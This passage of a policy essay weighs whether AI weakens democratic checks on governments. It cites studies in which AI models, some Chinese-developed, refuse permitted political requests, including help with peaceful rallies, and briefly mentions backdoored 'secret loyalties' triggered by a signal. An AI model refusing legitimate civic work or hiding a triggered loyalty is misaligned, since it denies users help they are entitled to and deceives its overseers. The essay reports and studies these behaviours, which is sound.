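Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used this method on ten models, keeping a political request the same and changing only the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse if the request concerned China than if it concerned a foreign or fictional place. Refusals depended more on whether the request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and the models even tended to refuse help with peaceful pro-government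 rallies. Any one refusal would have looked like ordinary caution. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, while only the user sees a refusal.

Testing pairs requires access to the version the agency uses, with its own instructions and data. It can also miss a bias that appears only in circumstances the testers did not try. Davidson and colleagues' "secret loyalties" are an extreme example, since a developer could train a system to behave normally until it received a particular signal.

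Critics who use commercial models face a further handicap. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in 2026 by asking them for material critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about places with restrictive governments and 14% of requests about places with permissive ones. If refusals also rose as a country's democracy declined, critics would get less help just as they needed more. The test cannot establish whether this happens, because it compared different countries.

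This premise is uncertain. AI can help overseers detect abuses, and in some kinds of work they may gain more than the agencies do. But in 2017 a tribunal had already explained the flaw in Robodebt and the government ignored it, so the scheme's critics did not lack capability. AI cannot make an agency release its files or obey a ruling. The premise may well be false if overseers have a legal right to complete records, but it is probably true if they don't.

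### Whether a government will exploit AI before the checks adapt

The claim that some government will do this can be likely even if the risk in each country is low. If 30 democracies each had an independent 5% chance of doing it over a decade, the chance of at least one case would be about 79%. Residents of any one country can infer very little about their own risk from that figure, because their country would still have a 95% chance of avoiding it.

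Past checks were slow, which gives some support to the premise. In the cases compared earlier, the median time before anyone exposed the problem was three years, and the European Union has since postponed some of its new safeguards. Moscow police traced Nikolay Glukhin through the metro's cameras after his one-man protest in 2019. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour only in 2023, after Russia had withdrawn from its jurisdiction. The decision remains a precedent for countries still under the court's jurisdiction.

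Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments often have the advantage at first, because advanced surveillance is expensive and needs central coordination. Later, they argue, people learn how it works and develop countermeasures. They recommend publicising the systems' failures, since exaggerated claims about AI frighten people into obedience. This may protect a protest movement in the long run, but it helps less if an executive needs an advantage for only one election.

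*Gradual Disempowerment* similarly warns that AI may develop much faster than regulators can adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they share the assumption of uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption has held so far. The more doubtful assumption is that institutions will stay much the same while the technology changes. Courts, cities and parliaments have sometimes responded quickly, as American judges did when students lost their records in 2025.

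Hungary is the most important recent test. V-Dem rated it an electoral autocracy, and its government could legally use facial recognition on people at a banned march, but it still lost the April 2026 election heavily and left office. This is strong evidence against the view that long democratic decline combined with surveillance powers makes a government impossible to remove.

The government's defeat is weaker evidence about more capable AI, because nothing public suggests that it used AI agents to monitor the opposition or penalise its supporters on a large scale. Voters therefore defeated a government that relied on older tools. This took them 16 years, during which the courts and press lost much of their independence. One defeat cannot show how often such governments lose, and Turkey's decline ended in a stable autocracy.

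Parliaments and courts could shorten the delay by acting before an abuse occurs. Tokson wants judges to assess AI surveillance assuming that police will use it everywhere and aggressively. Under his approach, police could search stored video after a reported crime, but only for relevant people and places, and courts or legislatures might prohibit software from generating its own crime reports. He also suggests that local civilian boards could decide whether to approve an AI system and which crimes it may police. An executive with a compliant parliament could repeal such rules, but it would have to do so in public.

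### Which premises hold and which checks are most exposed

The best-supported premise is that AI lets an executive do more with fewer people, at least for surveillance and paperwork. Some government will probably exploit this early, but that does not imply that established democracies in general will. The claim that abuses came to light because many people were involved is only partly right, since people outside the agencies exposed most publicly known abuses. The most uncertain questions are whether AI will refuse to help with abuses or report them, and whether overseers will fall behind. The answers depend heavily on choices developers and legislatures have yet to make.

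More capable AI would not affect every check equally:

| Check | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who refuse or leak | High | Software can do their work without them |
| Human review of each case | High | Staff cannot examine millions of decisions properly |
| Internal watchdogs | High | The executive controls their budgets and access |
| Journalists and campaigners | Medium | They could lose inside sources but can analyse documents faster |
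| Auditors | Medium | They could check every decision, but only with complete records |
| Courts | Lower | AI cannot overrule a judge, but people must learn of an abuse before they can sue |
| Elections | Lower | Millions of people vote in secret, but they need accurate voter rolls and reliable information |

The ranking assumes that judges and election officials remain independent. An executive can remove that independence without AI, as Turkey's did. The less exposed checks also depend on the others for evidence. People who receive written decisions from an automated system would still have something to take to a lawyer, but a secret search run by five people, with no log that an outsider can read, might leave no evidence.
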